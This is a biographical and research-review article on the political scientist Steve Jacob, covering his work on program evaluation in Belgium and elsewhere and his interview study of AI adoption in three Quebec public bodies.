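# Steve Jacob: from program evaluation to artificial intelligence in government

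## Career, institutions and collaborators

Steve Jacob is a full professor of political science at Université Laval, a French-language university in Quebec City. He studies how governments assess their own policies and, since the late 2010s, how they adopt digital tools and artificial intelligence (AI). He directs PerfEval, the university's research laboratory on the performance and evaluation of public action. He has also held the Research Chair on Public Administration in the Digital Age, which the Quebec government funded.

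Program evaluation, also called policy evaluation, is the systematic assessment of how officials carried out a public policy and what effects it had. Jacob (2004), in *L'institutionnalisation de l'évaluation des politiques publiques en Belgique*, described it as work that identifies, measures and appraises a policy's effects, outcomes and impacts. An evaluator can begin while a government is preparing or applying a measure, or after it has ended. *Qu’est-ce que l’évaluation des politiques publiques ?*, an explanatory page from IBSA, the Brussels region's statistics institute, lists effectiveness, relevance, cost-effectiveness, sustainability and coherence among the possible criteria. IBSA distinguishes evaluation from monitoring and audit. For a job-training scheme, for example, monitoring counts the people who enrolled, an audit checks whether the agency spent the money according to the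 rules, and an evaluation examines whether participants found work because of the scheme.

Much of Jacob's early work concerns the institutionalization of evaluation, meaning the rules, bodies and habits that make it a regular part of government rather than something a ministry does at its discretion.

Researchers in digital government, by contrast, study the administration itself. They might ask how a new case-management system affects the judgment of the staff who use it, or whether citizens can still reach a person after an online form replaces the counter. Their studies need not judge any policy. The two fields overlap because a government can evaluate an AI system much as it would any other program.

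### From Louvain to Laval

Jacob's documented career begins in the early 2000s at the Université catholique de Louvain in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium. He worked there in AURAP, a research group on public action, with the political scientist Frédéric Varone, who later moved to the Université de Genève. Belgium's federal office for scientific, technical and cultural affairs paid for a project in which Jacob and Varone surveyed federal bodies about evaluation, judged the quality of six existing evaluations and compared Belgium with France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. In 2003 they published *Évaluer l'action publique*, a book on the state of evaluation in Belgium.

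Jacob also taught evaluation at UCLouvain, where a 2004 course description lists him, misspelled as "Steve Jacobs", as an AURAP researcher and course leader. Each student had to write a ten-page critique of a recent Belgian evaluation report, using an analytical grid from the class, and defend it orally. In 2005 Peter Lang published Jacob's *Institutionnaliser l'évaluation des politiques publiques*, which was still on a UCLouvain reading list for master's students in 2017. It is unconfirmed whether the book grew out of a doctoral thesis, when Jacob received his doctorate, or which university granted it.

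The date of Jacob's move to Laval is also uncertain. The Louvain repository lists him at Laval for *Polity, Politics and Policy. Evaluation in Belgium* (Varone, Jacob and De Winter, 2005), an article on the slow growth of evaluation in that country. This is weak evidence that he was appointed by 2005, because a repository can attach an author's later post to an older article. The subjects of his articles also suggest a move around that time. Cairn.info's author page, *Steve Jacob*, includes two comparative pieces on European countries from 2004 and 2005, and one from 2006 on thirty years of program evaluation in Canada.

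By May 2021, Jacob was a full professor and the director of the PerfEval laboratory. *Politiques publiques*, his textbook with Schiffino, introduces him by both titles. The laboratory's founding date is unconfirmed.

Jacob's later publications on Cairn.info turn to the delivery of public services, and then to technology. A 2018 article examines the mystery shopper, a person who poses as an ordinary user to test a service. A 2021 article studies press coverage of reports by Quebec's ombudsman using automated content analysis, in which software sorts and counts features of large bodies of text. A 2022 literature review on social workers deals with digital change in government. Jacob's study of AI in Quebec public bodies came out the same year, and a book on algorithms followed in 2025.

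### The chair

The Quebec government had been planning a university chair on digital change for some time before its public launch. In *Création de l'Académie des transformations numériques* (Gouvernement du Québec, 11 June 2018), ministers committed C$6 million to a partnership with Laval. The money was for an academy to train public servants in digital skills and a research chair to analyse how digital change affects public service jobs, so that the government could forecast which skills and training its staff would need. Quebec made the plan as an employer of 61,422 public servants in more than 400 specialities, and tied it to its human resources strategy for 2018 to 2023.

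The chair formally launched on 18 November 2020, with Jacob as its holder. According to Université Laval's *Deux nouvelles chaires pour soutenir l’administration publique dans sa transformation numérique* (2020), it would study how digital transformation affects public employees, service provision and relations with the population. Digital transformation here means reorganizing public services and administrative work around digital technology. The chair planned in 2018 was to focus entirely on jobs, which were now one of three subjects.

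The chair's program combined several kinds of work:

- field studies inside public organizations, to analyse the effects of digital change there;
- monitoring of new research, in Quebec and abroad;
- promotion of innovative practices for digital transformation in public bodies;
- transfer of knowledge through public events and summaries of recent studies.

At the launch, Jacob argued that administrations need to master these technologies and anticipate their consequences for employees, users and society. Quebec's Treasury Board Secretariat, the government body that oversees public management, contributed C$1 million over five years. It is unconfirmed whether that money came out of the C$6 million of 2018.

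The chair's research probably began under the 2018 agreement, before the launch ceremony in November 2020. Justin Lawarée, a Belgian-trained political scientist and one of Jacob's closest collaborators on AI, lists in *Curriculum vitae* a post there as a research professional from 2018 to 2021. Lawarée may have misremembered the dates or used a later name for an earlier job. But the chair certainly existed before the ceremony, because Laval's political science department was already recruiting "in collaboration with" it for an assistant professorship on digital transformations of public administration. *Job Opportunity*, a notice from the Canadian Association of Programs in Public Administration (CAPPA), set 2 March 2020 as the deadline for applications. The 2018 announcement mentioned neither Jacob nor the chair's eventual title, so a start under that agreement remains an inference, and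 the chair's legal starting date is unconfirmed.

The launch was held jointly with the École nationale d'administration publique (ENAP), Quebec's graduate school of public administration. ENAP's chair, led by Daniel J. Caron and also supported by the Treasury Board Secretariat, deals with information governance, or how public bodies can make the most of the data and records they hold. Éric Caire, then the minister responsible for the government's digital transformation, welcomed the two universities as partners the state could rely on to realize its vision.

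The minister described the researchers in friendly terms, though their job includes finding out where the vision goes wrong. The Secretariat oversees the management of the administration the chair was to study. Its funding probably helps researchers get access, since agencies have reason to cooperate with a project their overseer has paid for. It also means that the chair's sponsor has a stake in the findings. The chair's public description doesn't indicate that the Secretariat could approve or block findings, but the connection is relevant to any study of Quebec's public bodies that the chair produced.

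The chair's five years of funding ended in 2023 if they began in 2018, or in November 2025 if they began at the public launch. Jacob still had the title of chair holder in 2022, when Obvia, the Quebec-based International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, presented one of his studies. In a notice about a 2025 prize, Université Laval described him as a professor in the political science department and didn't mention the chair, but the notice was a short news item, so the omission is weak evidence that the chair had ended. Whether it continued after its first grant is unconfirmed.

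### Advice to government and work at Obvia

Jacob also helped the Treasury Board Secretariat (Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor) outside his work with the chair. The Secretariat thanked him as one of the experts who contributed to its *Glossaire des termes usuels en mesure de performance et en évaluation*, a glossary of performance measurement and evaluation terms. The others included academics from the Université du Québec à Montréal, Concordia University and ENAP. Such a glossary has some practical use, because two ministries that define "outcome" differently cannot compare their results.

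The same public body was again a client for Jacob's work on AI. In 2021 he and Lawarée wrote an 18-page research note for Obvia to accompany the Secretariat's part in an intergovernmental meeting at UNESCO to negotiate the draft Recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation that November.

They had done similar work before. Lawarée also lists two notes from 2019, written for Obvia with Jacob and six other colleagues, one on the difficulties of bringing AI into Quebec's administration and one on ways for a public body to buy AI from suppliers. A 25-page report on the potential of such systems, and on what makes their introduction succeed, followed in 2020. These subjects are practical, since a ministry buying a system whose performance depends on the ministry's data needs a different sort of contract than it would for desks.

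Jacob was Obvia's director in charge of collaboration with public stakeholders, responsible for the observatory's links with government bodies. The post is part of the Executive Committee, which makes sure the scientific orientations set by a separate Scientific Committee are carried out. When he left, Obvia credited him with a key role in shaping and carrying out those orientations, particularly through work with public bodies. Hugo Loiseau, a professor of applied politics at the Université de Sherbrooke, has since succeeded him, though the date of the handover is unconfirmed.

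### Collaborators and the 2021 textbook

Most of Jacob's regular co-authors have worked with him on either program evaluation or artificial intelligence in government, but not both. Varone worked with him on studies of how Belgium and other countries organize evaluation. Pierre-Marc Daigneault, a Laval specialist in public administration, worked with Jacob on participatory evaluation, in which people with a stake in a program help to assess it. According to Université Laval, Daigneault also studies administrative burden and why people fail to claim social benefits they are entitled to.

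Seima Souissi, also of Laval, is one of Jacob's co-authors on digital topics. They reviewed the international literature on how digital change alters social workers' roles and the skills they need.

Lawarée worked first on evaluation and then on artificial intelligence in government. He studied policy evaluation at the Université de Liège and took a doctorate at Louvain on the Walloon government's policy of building regional industrial clusters. His postdoctoral project was on meta-evaluation, which judges the quality of evaluations against professional standards. In 2019 he, Jacob and Mathieu Ouimet, another Laval political scientist, published a scoping review, a study that maps existing research, on four decades of attempts to synthesize knowledge in the field of evaluation. The next year Lawarée and Jacob wrote about European governments' adoption of AI-based applications for tracing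 the spread of COVID-19. In 2022 they produced a study of government AI strategies, which Obvia's *Report on Public Policy Tools in Government AI Strategies Released* presented to the public. Lawarée joined ENAP as an assistant professor in June of that year.

The two also worked on public sector ethics. In 2019, they and three colleagues completed a 125-page report for Laval's institute of applied ethics on the governance and integrity of large public infrastructure projects. An article on the risk factors in such projects followed in 2020. Ethics is a smaller strand of Jacob's work, but it predates his main publications on AI, and experience studying who is accountable for badly run public projects is useful for studying who is accountable for badly run algorithms.

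Nathalie Schiffino, a full professor of political science at UCLouvain, worked with Jacob on public policy analysis more broadly. She co-wrote the mystery-shopper article, and in May 2021 the two published *Politiques publiques*, a French-language textbook in a series meant to take stock of political science in French. The book covers theories of public policy, the stages of a policy, the people and organizations involved, and the levels of government at which they make decisions. Lawarée contributed three chapters on Europe: one on its regions, one on how European integration changes national policies, and one on how states turn European directives into national law.

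According to the editors, Jacob and Schiffino, policy analysts in the late twentieth century built concepts and models to understand individual sectors, such as finance, health or education. The problems governments now face cut across sectors. The editors name participation, sustainability and climate, and digitalization and AI, and they ask how the classic tools of policy analysis can help to understand them. The textbook thus presents AI as a hard new case for an existing discipline, which helps explain where AI fits in Jacob's work. Geert Bouckaert, the public administration scholar who wrote the preface, doubted that mastering last century's methods would be enough and called for closer ties with psychology, epidemiology and the digital sciences.

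### The Kernaghan Award and the municipal project

In 2025 the Canadian Association of Programs in Public Administration (CAPPA) gave Jacob its Kenneth Kernaghan Award for Excellence in Research. The yearly prize, named for a Brock University scholar who wrote on public service ethics, recognizes research productivity, quality and influence. CAPPA's *Winner of the 2025 Kenneth Kernaghan Award for Excellence in Research* (2025) credits Jacob with thirteen books, including co-written and co-edited ones, and 67 peer-reviewed articles, in English and French. The association listed digital public administration and AI in government first among his subjects, ahead of public sector ethics and of policy and program evaluation, the field in which he had established his reputation.

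Around the same time, Jacob won a grant from Obvia to study how Quebec's municipalities use AI in the face of climate change. Université Laval reported that his partners are the Union des municipalités du Québec, which represents towns and cities, and the provincial environment ministry. The project extends his research on AI from provincial agencies to local government, where a small town may have to judge a flood-prediction tool without a data specialist on staff. The project had no findings yet when the university announced the grant.

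## Surveys and comparisons of how governments evaluate their policies

Jacob relied mostly on questionnaires, expert ratings and close reading of evaluation reports to study whether governments evaluate their policies and whether anyone acts on the results.

### The Belgian survey and the six evaluations

The Belgian project of the early 2000s began with a questionnaire to federal public bodies. In *L'évaluation des politiques publiques en Belgique*, Jacob and Varone reported that 56% of the bodies that replied used evaluation to manage and steer policy. They considered this very high, because academics and public servants generally assumed that Belgium evaluated little. The typical evaluation looked back at a program of action. An internal evaluator carried it out using qualitative and quantitative methods, and involved the officials concerned. Respondents reported publishing the results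 for a wide audience and taking them into account in 97% of cases. The resulting changes to the policy and to the organization running it were marginal.

For the meta-evaluation, Jacob and Varone examined six federal evaluations, which covered the decriminalization of abortion, the city of Tournai's security contract, the management of development funds by non-governmental organizations, simpler administration for businesses, federal employment policy, and state aid to victims of intentional violence.

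None of the six reports had led to a substantial change in policy. Politicians showed little interest in them, even where a law required the evaluation. The few political debates that followed were mostly partisan disputes and hardly addressed the problems the evaluators raised.

Jacob and Varone traced much of this to the terms of reference, the document in which a client sets out what an evaluator should examine. These often lacked detail, and some evaluations had none. The people in charge had given little thought beforehand to the questions, the methods or the political use of the answers, and evaluators rarely managed to correct those choices later. The administration dominated the process, while ministers, members of parliament and the policies' intended beneficiaries played small roles. So the reports focused more on how agencies had carried out a policy than on its effects on people,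 and recommended that those agencies make small adjustments.

The six evaluations did well on ethics, with no sign of bias or personal conflicts of interest. Their accuracy and practicality were satisfactory, though Jacob and Varone saw room for improvement. They were weakest on political usefulness. Some reports were hard to read or came out at a bad time, and readers could not easily tell the conclusions from value judgments.

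The 97% figure and the six cases conflict less than they first appear to. An agency can take a report into account by changing a form, and the survey respondents described marginal changes. The six reports recommended similarly small changes to the officials who would have to apply them. The 97% figure therefore probably reflects use by administrators, whereas the meta-evaluation also looked for use by politicians.

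There are still reasons to be wary of the survey figures. The respondents spoke for bodies that had evaluated their own work, and few officials will say on a questionnaire that their employer ignored its own report. The 56% also covers only the bodies that replied. A body that never evaluates has less reason to answer questions about evaluation, so the true share may have been lower. But the survey did show, as six reports could not have, that evaluation reached well beyond a few enthusiasts, at least by the officials' own idea of what evaluation is.

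Six cases are also too few to give a reliable rate of political use. If one Belgian evaluation in ten led to a major policy change, a random sample of six would still include no such case about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If one in three did, the chance would fall to about 9%. So if the six were typical, major changes were probably uncommon but may have happened occasionally.

Close reading is better for finding out why a report has little effect, because a researcher can trace a weak mandate to a report that no minister had asked for. Jacob and Varone concluded that evaluation in Belgium suffered more from a shortage of committed political clients than from resistance by the officials whose work was being evaluated.

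### Four countries and three models

For the third step, Jacob and Varone looked for arrangements that Belgium might adapt by comparing it with France, Switzerland and the Netherlands, which all had more experience with evaluation.

In France, several bodies competed over evaluation because none wanted to leave it to the others. People also disagreed about whether it was a form of control or a democratic exercise open to many participants. In Switzerland, research programs that started in the late 1980s produced a community of evaluators, and people who moved from universities into government took their knowledge with them. But Swiss practice was poorly coordinated, and some offices stretched the meaning of "evaluation" to protect jobs. The Dutch system grew out of budget reforms. Ministries built up their practice over decades, and general evaluation clauses later made it uniform. The finance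 ministry and the Court of Audit were at the centre of the system, and academics were largely outside it.

Jacob returned to these four countries in a 2005 article, which Cairn.info lists as *The Influence of Actors and Structures in the Institutionalization of Policy Evaluation*. Actors are the people and organizations that promote or resist evaluation, and structures are the rules and institutions within which they work. Both appear in the earlier country studies. Individuals who moved between universities and government mattered a great deal in Switzerland, while budget procedures mattered more in the Netherlands. This distinction matters in practice because a government can copy another country's evaluation council more easily than it can find people like those who made it effective.

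Jacob and Varone set out three possible models for Belgium.

| Model | Who would be in charge | Expected strengths | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Evaluation officers in federal ministries, who would hire outside evaluators by tender | Knowledge of the policy; acceptance by the officials who run it | Neglect of policies that cross ministries and of effects on the public; capture by the administration |
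| Parliamentary | Parliamentary bodies or the Court of Audit | A direct link between findings and new laws | Partisan use; members' interest may not last |
| Pluralist | A new Federal Evaluation Council | Involvement of everyone with a stake; a good fit with Belgium's habit of negotiation | Conflict with existing control bodies; uneven expertise; cost |

The council was the survey respondents' first choice, though only 28.1% supported it. The executive model was closest to existing practice, but it risked preserving the administrative dominance that Jacob and Varone had criticized in the six evaluations. The parliamentary model would supply the missing political client, but it depended on members of parliament, who for years had not given any such proposal a majority.

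Jacob and Varone did not choose between the three. They called for a parliamentary debate and made eight proposals, which included writing evaluation clauses into federal laws, repeating meta-evaluations at regular intervals and teaching evaluation at universities.

### Why Belgium lagged

In his 2004 article, Jacob attributed the lack of evaluation in Belgium to three factors: weak commitment from parliament and political staff, a fragmented civil service with little autonomy, and the dominance of political parties. In 2005, Varone and colleagues also cited the parties' dominance and the weak parliament, but their third factor was federalization, the gradual transfer of powers from the national government to Belgium's regions and language communities.

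Party dominance, or "partitocracy", matters because Belgian policies are, as Varone and his co-authors described them, delicate compromises among four to six coalition parties. A finding that one of these policies doesn't work may reopen the bargain behind it, so party leaders have reason to resist evaluation. In *Belgium*, a later account of evaluation there, Pattyn and De Peuter added that ministers' large personal staffs dominate the drafting of policy. They also argued that decades of constitutional reform had used up political and administrative energy that might have gone into building analytical capacity.

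The explanation is plausible, but some parts are stronger than others. Switzerland and the Netherlands also have coalition governments, and Switzerland is also a federation, yet both countries evaluated more than Belgium did. Neither coalition government nor federalism can therefore be a sufficient cause. The argument is stronger if it rests on the parties' control over ministers and parliament and on the disruption of becoming a federation. Varone and colleagues noted that the Belgian evidence also cast doubt on several existing hypotheses about how evaluation spreads between democracies.

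### The 2015 international survey

In 2015 Jacob, Sandra Speer and Jan-Eric Furubo published a much wider comparison, *The institutionalization of evaluation matters*. It updated the *International Atlas of Evaluation*, a 2002 book that Furubo had co-edited. Klier and Sanz (2026), in *National Evaluation Systems Under Review*, compared the update with four other tools for assessing national evaluation systems. The update covered 19 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries: 12 in Europe, 2 in North America and 5 in the Asia-Pacific region.

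Experts rated each country on the nine indicators from the 2002 book:

- evaluation takes place in many policy domains;
- evaluators from different disciplines are available;
- there is a national debate about evaluation;
- a national evaluation society exists;
- the government has arrangements for conducting evaluations and spreading their results;
- parliament has similar arrangements;
- each policy domain has a plurality of evaluators or evaluating institutions;
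- the supreme audit institution, which audits the state's accounts, also evaluates;
- evaluations examine outcomes as well as inputs and outputs.

Seventy-eight experts took part, four or five for each country, drawn from the public sector, the private sector and universities. Switzerland, Canada and Finland ranked highest. Evaluation had continued to mature across the countries studied since 2002, but Jacob, Speer and Furubo stressed that these countries had not all followed the same path. The OECD's *Making policy evaluation happen* cites their observation that few people have made claims about how governments should build evaluation into their institutions.

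The 2002 and 2015 scores can be compared because they use the same indicators, but only roughly. In 2002 the book's editors settled each score in discussion with the author of the country chapter, whereas the 2015 scores came from a survey, so some of the apparent change could come from the new method. Four or five informants are also few for an entire country, and one unusually harsh judge can shift the result.

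Klier and Sanz also criticized the update for paying little attention to levels of government below the national one. This gap matters most in federations such as Canada and Switzerland, where provinces and cantons make much of the policy. They noted that the developers of three later assessment tools had used the 2002 book and its update as basic references.

Belgium was not among the 19 countries. Pattyn and De Peuter later obtained the questionnaire from Jacob, based their own on it and received answers from eleven respondents. They found major progress by 2017. Belgium had two evaluation associations, more training and more frequent evaluations, and its Court of Audit was moving towards judging the results of policies. But other countries had also progressed, so Belgium had probably not made up for its slow start, although no panel had rated it alongside the others.

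Progress was also weaker at the federal level, which Jacob and Varone had surveyed, than in the regions. A federal parliamentary committee for evaluating legislation was active from 2011 to 2014 and afterwards still formally existed but did no work.

Jacob and Varone had earlier proposed putting evaluation clauses in federal laws and leaving the administration to apply them. Experience in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region, suggests that such clauses achieve little unless someone checks that they are followed. Staff of the Flemish parliament counted 285 reporting clauses in decrees from 1971 to 2013. About 38 explicitly required an evaluation for parliament, but only six of those led to one. Pattyn and De Peuter attribute this to a lack of strict follow-up.

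A 2015 survey of senior Flemish officials, to which 186 of 368 replied, also partly supports the older diagnosis. Sixty-four percent said their own division mostly or always initiated evaluations, and just 16% named parliament as the most common or only source of demand. Half, however, pointed to requests from the minister, which is more political demand than Jacob and Varone found in their six federal cases.

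### Measuring participation in evaluation

Jacob and Varone had criticized the six Belgian evaluations for involving too few people. To compare evaluations on this point, a researcher must first decide what counts as participation. Cullen and Coryn (2011) found surprising variation in how people use the term "participatory evaluation". Some apply it whenever evaluators interview or survey a program's recipients.

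Daigneault and Jacob (2009), in *Participatory Evaluation Measurement Instrument*, set a stricter test. They adapted an earlier framework by the evaluation scholars J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore into a score from 0 to 1. Daigneault was the main author. Jacob added to the literature review, helped settle the indicators and improved several drafts, according to Daigneault (2012) in *La participation à l’évaluation*, the doctoral thesis Jacob supervised.

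The instrument covers three dimensions, each with five possible values (0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1):

- **Extent of involvement (E)** is the number of evaluation tasks in which people other than the evaluator take part. There are four tasks, worth 0.25 each: choosing the questions and methods, collecting and analysing data, forming judgments and recommendations, and reporting the findings.
- **Diversity of participants (D)** is the number of types of people involved, again worth 0.25 each: decision-makers, the staff who deliver the program, the people it affects, and civil society.
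- **Control (C)** is the participants' share of power over the process, from none to all. The rater judges this as a whole, taking account of formal authority and of informal influence such as expertise or money.

The overall score is the lowest of the three dimension scores, or P = min(E, D, C). An evaluation must score at least 0.25 on every dimension to count as participatory.

Suppose the staff of a job-training scheme help to collect and analyse data and to report the findings, while trainees help only with the data. This counts as two tasks, because the data work is counted once even though both groups do it, so E is 0.50. Staff and trainees are two types of participant, so D is also 0.50. If the evaluator keeps most of the control, C is 0.25 and the overall score is 0.25, which means limited participation. Averaging the three values would give 0.42. If the evaluator made every decision,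 C and the overall score would both be 0, but the average would still be 0.33.

Daigneault and Jacob chose the minimum because they regarded all three dimensions as necessary. In their view, people who attend every meeting without influencing anything are involved but don't participate. Within the first two dimensions, however, any task or type of participant can substitute for another.

The score doesn't measure how intensely people engage or how varied they are within each type. It also leaves out the decision to start an evaluation, the writing of its terms of reference and the use of its results. Leaving out these stages is a serious omission because, in the Belgian cases, decisions made before the technical work began had largely determined what the evaluators could find. Daigneault and Jacob acknowledged the score's limits and defended them as necessary to keep it simple.

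Anne Cullen and others doubted that the instrument was reliable or valid, and Daigneault and Jacob had themselves conceded that the rules for scoring control were incomplete. Daigneault, Jacob and Tremblay (2012) responded by testing the instrument in *Measuring Stakeholder Participation in Evaluation*. Two trained research assistants separately scored 40 evaluations from published articles. The researchers also asked the articles' authors to score their own cases and received 25 fully usable replies.

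An early trial on four cases went badly, with no agreement beyond chance on the types of people involved. The team revised its coding manual and tried again with better results. The table gives the final figures as intraclass correlations, which measure agreement. A value of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor.

| Dimension | Between the two assistants (40 cases) | Between assistants and authors (25 cases) |
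|---|---|---|
| Extent of involvement | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Diversity of participants | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Control | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Overall score | 0.53 | 0.40 |

The assistants agreed with each other most, and with the authors least, on the extent of involvement. Daigneault and colleagues suggested that the assistants and authors differed because the authors had no training in the instrument, the articles were incomplete, and memories had faded, as the articles were more than ten years old on average. These explanations are plausible, but they also mean that two people can reliably extract the same score from an article without that score accurately reflecting what happened. The instrument is probably safer when used by someone who can observe the evaluation or question the people involved.

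In a second check, the researchers compared the authors' answers with their scores on an established scale of involvement. The overall scores had a moderate correlation of 0.44, as predicted. For extent of involvement, the researchers had expected a strong correlation because both tools are meant to measure the same thing, but they found a moderate one of 0.52. They concluded that the instrument can produce reliable and valid scores, but rated the evidence from the authors' own scoring as weak.

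The research assistants also objected to the minimum rule as counterintuitive and preferred an average. In a further study, Daigneault and Jacob examined the authors' comments on their cases' scores, and then replaced the strict rule with a hybrid structure. Daigneault reported that the revised scores better matched the authors' own opinions of how participatory their evaluations had been. The US National Academy of Medicine has since reprinted Daigneault and Jacob's instrument for a project on community engagement in health care, crediting the 2009 article.

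## Interviews in three Quebec public bodies that adopted AI

In *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique au Québec*, Jacob and Souissi (2022) examined three Quebec public bodies with AI projects. Between 26 January and 20 April 2021, they held 20 interviews, averaging about an hour, with managers, computer specialists and employees whose work the tools affected. They also read the organizations' documents when they could get them. Obvia helped select the cases and funded the research with support from Quebec's public research funds. Jacob and Souissi identify the organizations only as Alpha, Beta and Delta, and do not link the quotations to any of them.

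| | Alpha | Beta | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Decides simple applications | Transcribes summaries of calls in a call centre | Helps citizens find administrative information |
| Origin | Too many applications for the staff | An innovation unit's search for uses of AI | Exploratory work around a strategic plan |
| Stage in early 2021 | In use since the early 2010s | Pilot just completed | Developed but not launched |
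| Interviews | 8 | 6 | 6 |

### How Alpha processes applications

Alpha's system is the only one of the three that makes decisions about people. Before Alpha introduced it, applications had reached about a million a year, and regulations required an answer to some types within 24 hours. Employees were retiring, and budget limits made it hard to replace them. Outside consultants suggested that software could handle the simpler cases from start to finish. Alpha began work on the idea in 2008 with a Montreal computing research centre, which supplied an expert in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

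The process has five steps:

1. Every application passes through the system, which picks out the types it can handle. Employees deal with the rest.
2. The system examines the eligible files and approves those that satisfy its rules.
3. When the system refuses a file, an employee examines the application again and makes the final decision.
4. Employees check a sample of the system's decisions and report errors to the computer specialists.
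5. A four-person committee, which includes two employees of the service, reviews data on the system every week and makes sure that it follows changes in the law.

Applicants can also report mistakes to a call centre, which Alpha set up because it expected more complaints.

At first, the system sent employees detailed messages with the files it had refused. The messages confused them, and managers noticed that this confusion lowered employees' trust in the system. The managers replaced the detailed messages with a generic one, so employees now treat each refused file as if nobody had processed it. This probably also made the second examination more independent, since a clerk who has just read the reasons for a refusal may be inclined to agree with them.

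Employees checked one automated decision in 10 during the first months, and later one in 60. Meanwhile, the system went from handling 4% of eligible files to 33% after an upgrade and about 55% by the time of the interviews. Employees still decided almost half of the eligible files at that point. The system's 55% share equals 35% of all applications, which implies that about 64% of applications were of an eligible type.

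### What the error rates measure

In its quality checks, Alpha had to correct 0.4% of the system's decisions and 1% of employees' decisions. Jacob and Souissi point out that employees handle much more complex files, which could explain their higher error rate. A fair test would give both the same simple files, but the study reports no such test.

Jacob and Souissi do not discuss how human review of refusals affects the system's 0.4% error rate. If an employee makes the final decision whenever the system refuses a file, the only decisions the system makes alone are approvals, so the rate may be a poor measure of how often it wrongly refuses people. Suppose it refuses 1,000 files, 100 of which satisfy the rules. If employees catch all 100, those applicants get the right answer a little later, and Alpha has no final decision to correct. The error rate would be the same if the system had wrongly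 refused no one. According to the study, checks found that the system was right about most of the files it refused, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%.

Complaints may also distort the comparison. People have more reason to call when an employee wrongly refuses them than when the system wrongly approves them. Alpha learns of some errors from these calls, so it may discover a larger share of its employees' mistakes than of the system's.

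The 0.4% is still a useful measure of wrongful approvals, which employees had feared most when the system arrived. At a million applications a year, the system would decide about 350,000, and a check of one in 60 would cover about 5,800 of them. A 0.4% rate would produce about 23 errors in that sample, enough to make a much higher rate unlikely if Alpha picks the files at random. Across all 350,000 decisions, the same rate would mean about 1,400 wrong ones a year. But Alpha can't use the figure to justify dropping the human review of refusals, because it doesn't show what would happen without that review.

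### What Alpha told applicants

At first, Alpha didn't announce that software decided some applications. Few people knew much about AI at the time, and Alpha assumed that applicants would take offence if a machine made a mistake in their case. Employees told applicants that their requests were always checked, although people looked at only a sample of the system's approvals. More and more applicants worked out that the process was automated because some answers came back so quickly. Alpha had stopped hiding the automation some years before the interviews, but had not necessarily publicized it.

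To protect the system's credibility and Alpha's reputation, the employees who take applicants' calls don't blame the system when it makes a mistake. Some of them are uncomfortable with this and think Alpha should admit the system's errors, since people make errors too. They have a good case, because a faulty rule in the software can affect every similar file, while a clerk's slip may affect only one. An applicant who doesn't know about the software can't ask about such a fault.

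Several people at Alpha considered the early silence legitimate because the public didn't understand AI. This is a weak defence, because public ignorance is also a reason to explain more. Jacob and Souissi concluded more generally that organizations must update an AI system's ethical rules as regularly as its software.

### The call-centre tool and the citizens' assistant

Alpha's employees hardly had to change their routines, whereas Beta's call-centre agents had to use their tool during real calls. An agent says certain phrases to start the transcription and then sums up the caller's request aloud. The software transcribes this summary for the department that will handle the request. Beta chose the call centre partly for privacy reasons, because it already recorded calls there with callers' consent.

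The first version of the tool had bugs and made calls longer. All the agents in the pilot wanted to leave at some point, and one did after a few days. Another hated the tool for up to two months but eventually didn't want to give it up. That agent had spent time with the developer almost every day, going over what failed and what to add.

The developers later added functions for supervisors. A manager used to listen to five or six of each agent's calls a month. The new tool analyses every call and reports, for instance, whether agents give their names and seem to be in a good mood. Participants said agents didn't see this as extra surveillance, but the evidence is thin because the pilot was small and the agents had not worked under such measurement for long. Jacob and Souissi left the effects of workplace monitoring to future research.

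Delta's assistant was supposed to let citizens ask questions in their own words on Delta's website and to offer help when someone seemed lost. Delta had already abandoned another AI tool because it didn't meet the standards of Delta's professionals. The developers had shown the new assistant to the rest of the project team, but no citizen had used it yet, so the case can show how a public body plans such a tool but not whether the tool works.

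### Jobs, lost expertise and ageing tools

None of the three organizations had cut jobs because of AI. Alpha needed more staff than before because applications kept increasing. Participants at Delta thought one post was at risk, that of a telephone operator who helps clients find information. Many employees had feared for their jobs at first. The fear faded, but they still expected technology to eliminate some occupations in the long run.

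Alpha's experience is weak evidence that automation spares jobs. Alpha adopted the system because it could not hire enough people, so layoffs were unlikely from the start. The study does not estimate how many clerks Alpha would have needed to process the other 35% of applications by hand, which would be a more relevant comparison. Employees had come to depend on the system, which they named Bill. One participant said that she would curl up in her office and cry if the organization gave it up. But another said that work becomes more tiring when a machine takes all the easy files.

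The loss of technical expertise was a more immediate problem. Only one person on Alpha's team still understood how the system worked, and most interviewees there thought it had stagnated and no longer met all of Alpha's needs. Delta's data scientist, who had led the assistant's development, left before its launch. Public bodies struggle to compete with private employers for such specialists, and some run a project with a single full-time expert. Tendering can also take months, so several participants wanted contracting rules better suited to AI.

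These staffing problems also affect Alpha's safeguards, which depend on someone being able to correct the software when employees report errors or the committee finds that the law has changed.

### The advice and its limits

Jacob and Souissi advise public bodies to start from a service need rather than from a wish to use AI. One participant compared this to driving from Montreal to Quebec City, which requires only a Toyota Corolla, not a Ferrari. The cases fit this advice, since Alpha was the only body that began with a clear need and the only one with a system in full operation. But Alpha also started about ten years before the others, which could explain the difference just as well.

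They also recommend preparing employees early, explaining the project openly, involving future users in the design and supporting them once the tool arrives. Managers suggested introducing a tool to one group of employees at a time, so that a fault doesn't disrupt the whole service. The evidence for involving users comes mostly from Beta, where the tool improved noticeably after agents tested it for two months.

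Employees accepted AI faster when it worked more autonomously, because it disturbed their routines less. This finding is useful to managers, but employees' acceptance is a poor guide to the risk for the public, since the tool they accepted most easily was the one that made decisions about applicants.

Jacob and Souissi did not interview applicants or callers, so their claims about better service rely on staff accounts and on surveys that participants described. They acknowledge that they touched only briefly on users' perspective and that three cases chosen for variety don't allow much generalization. Anonymity probably made employees more candid, particularly about disclosure, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Alpha's error rates or finding out whether Beta extended its pilot and Delta launched its assistant.

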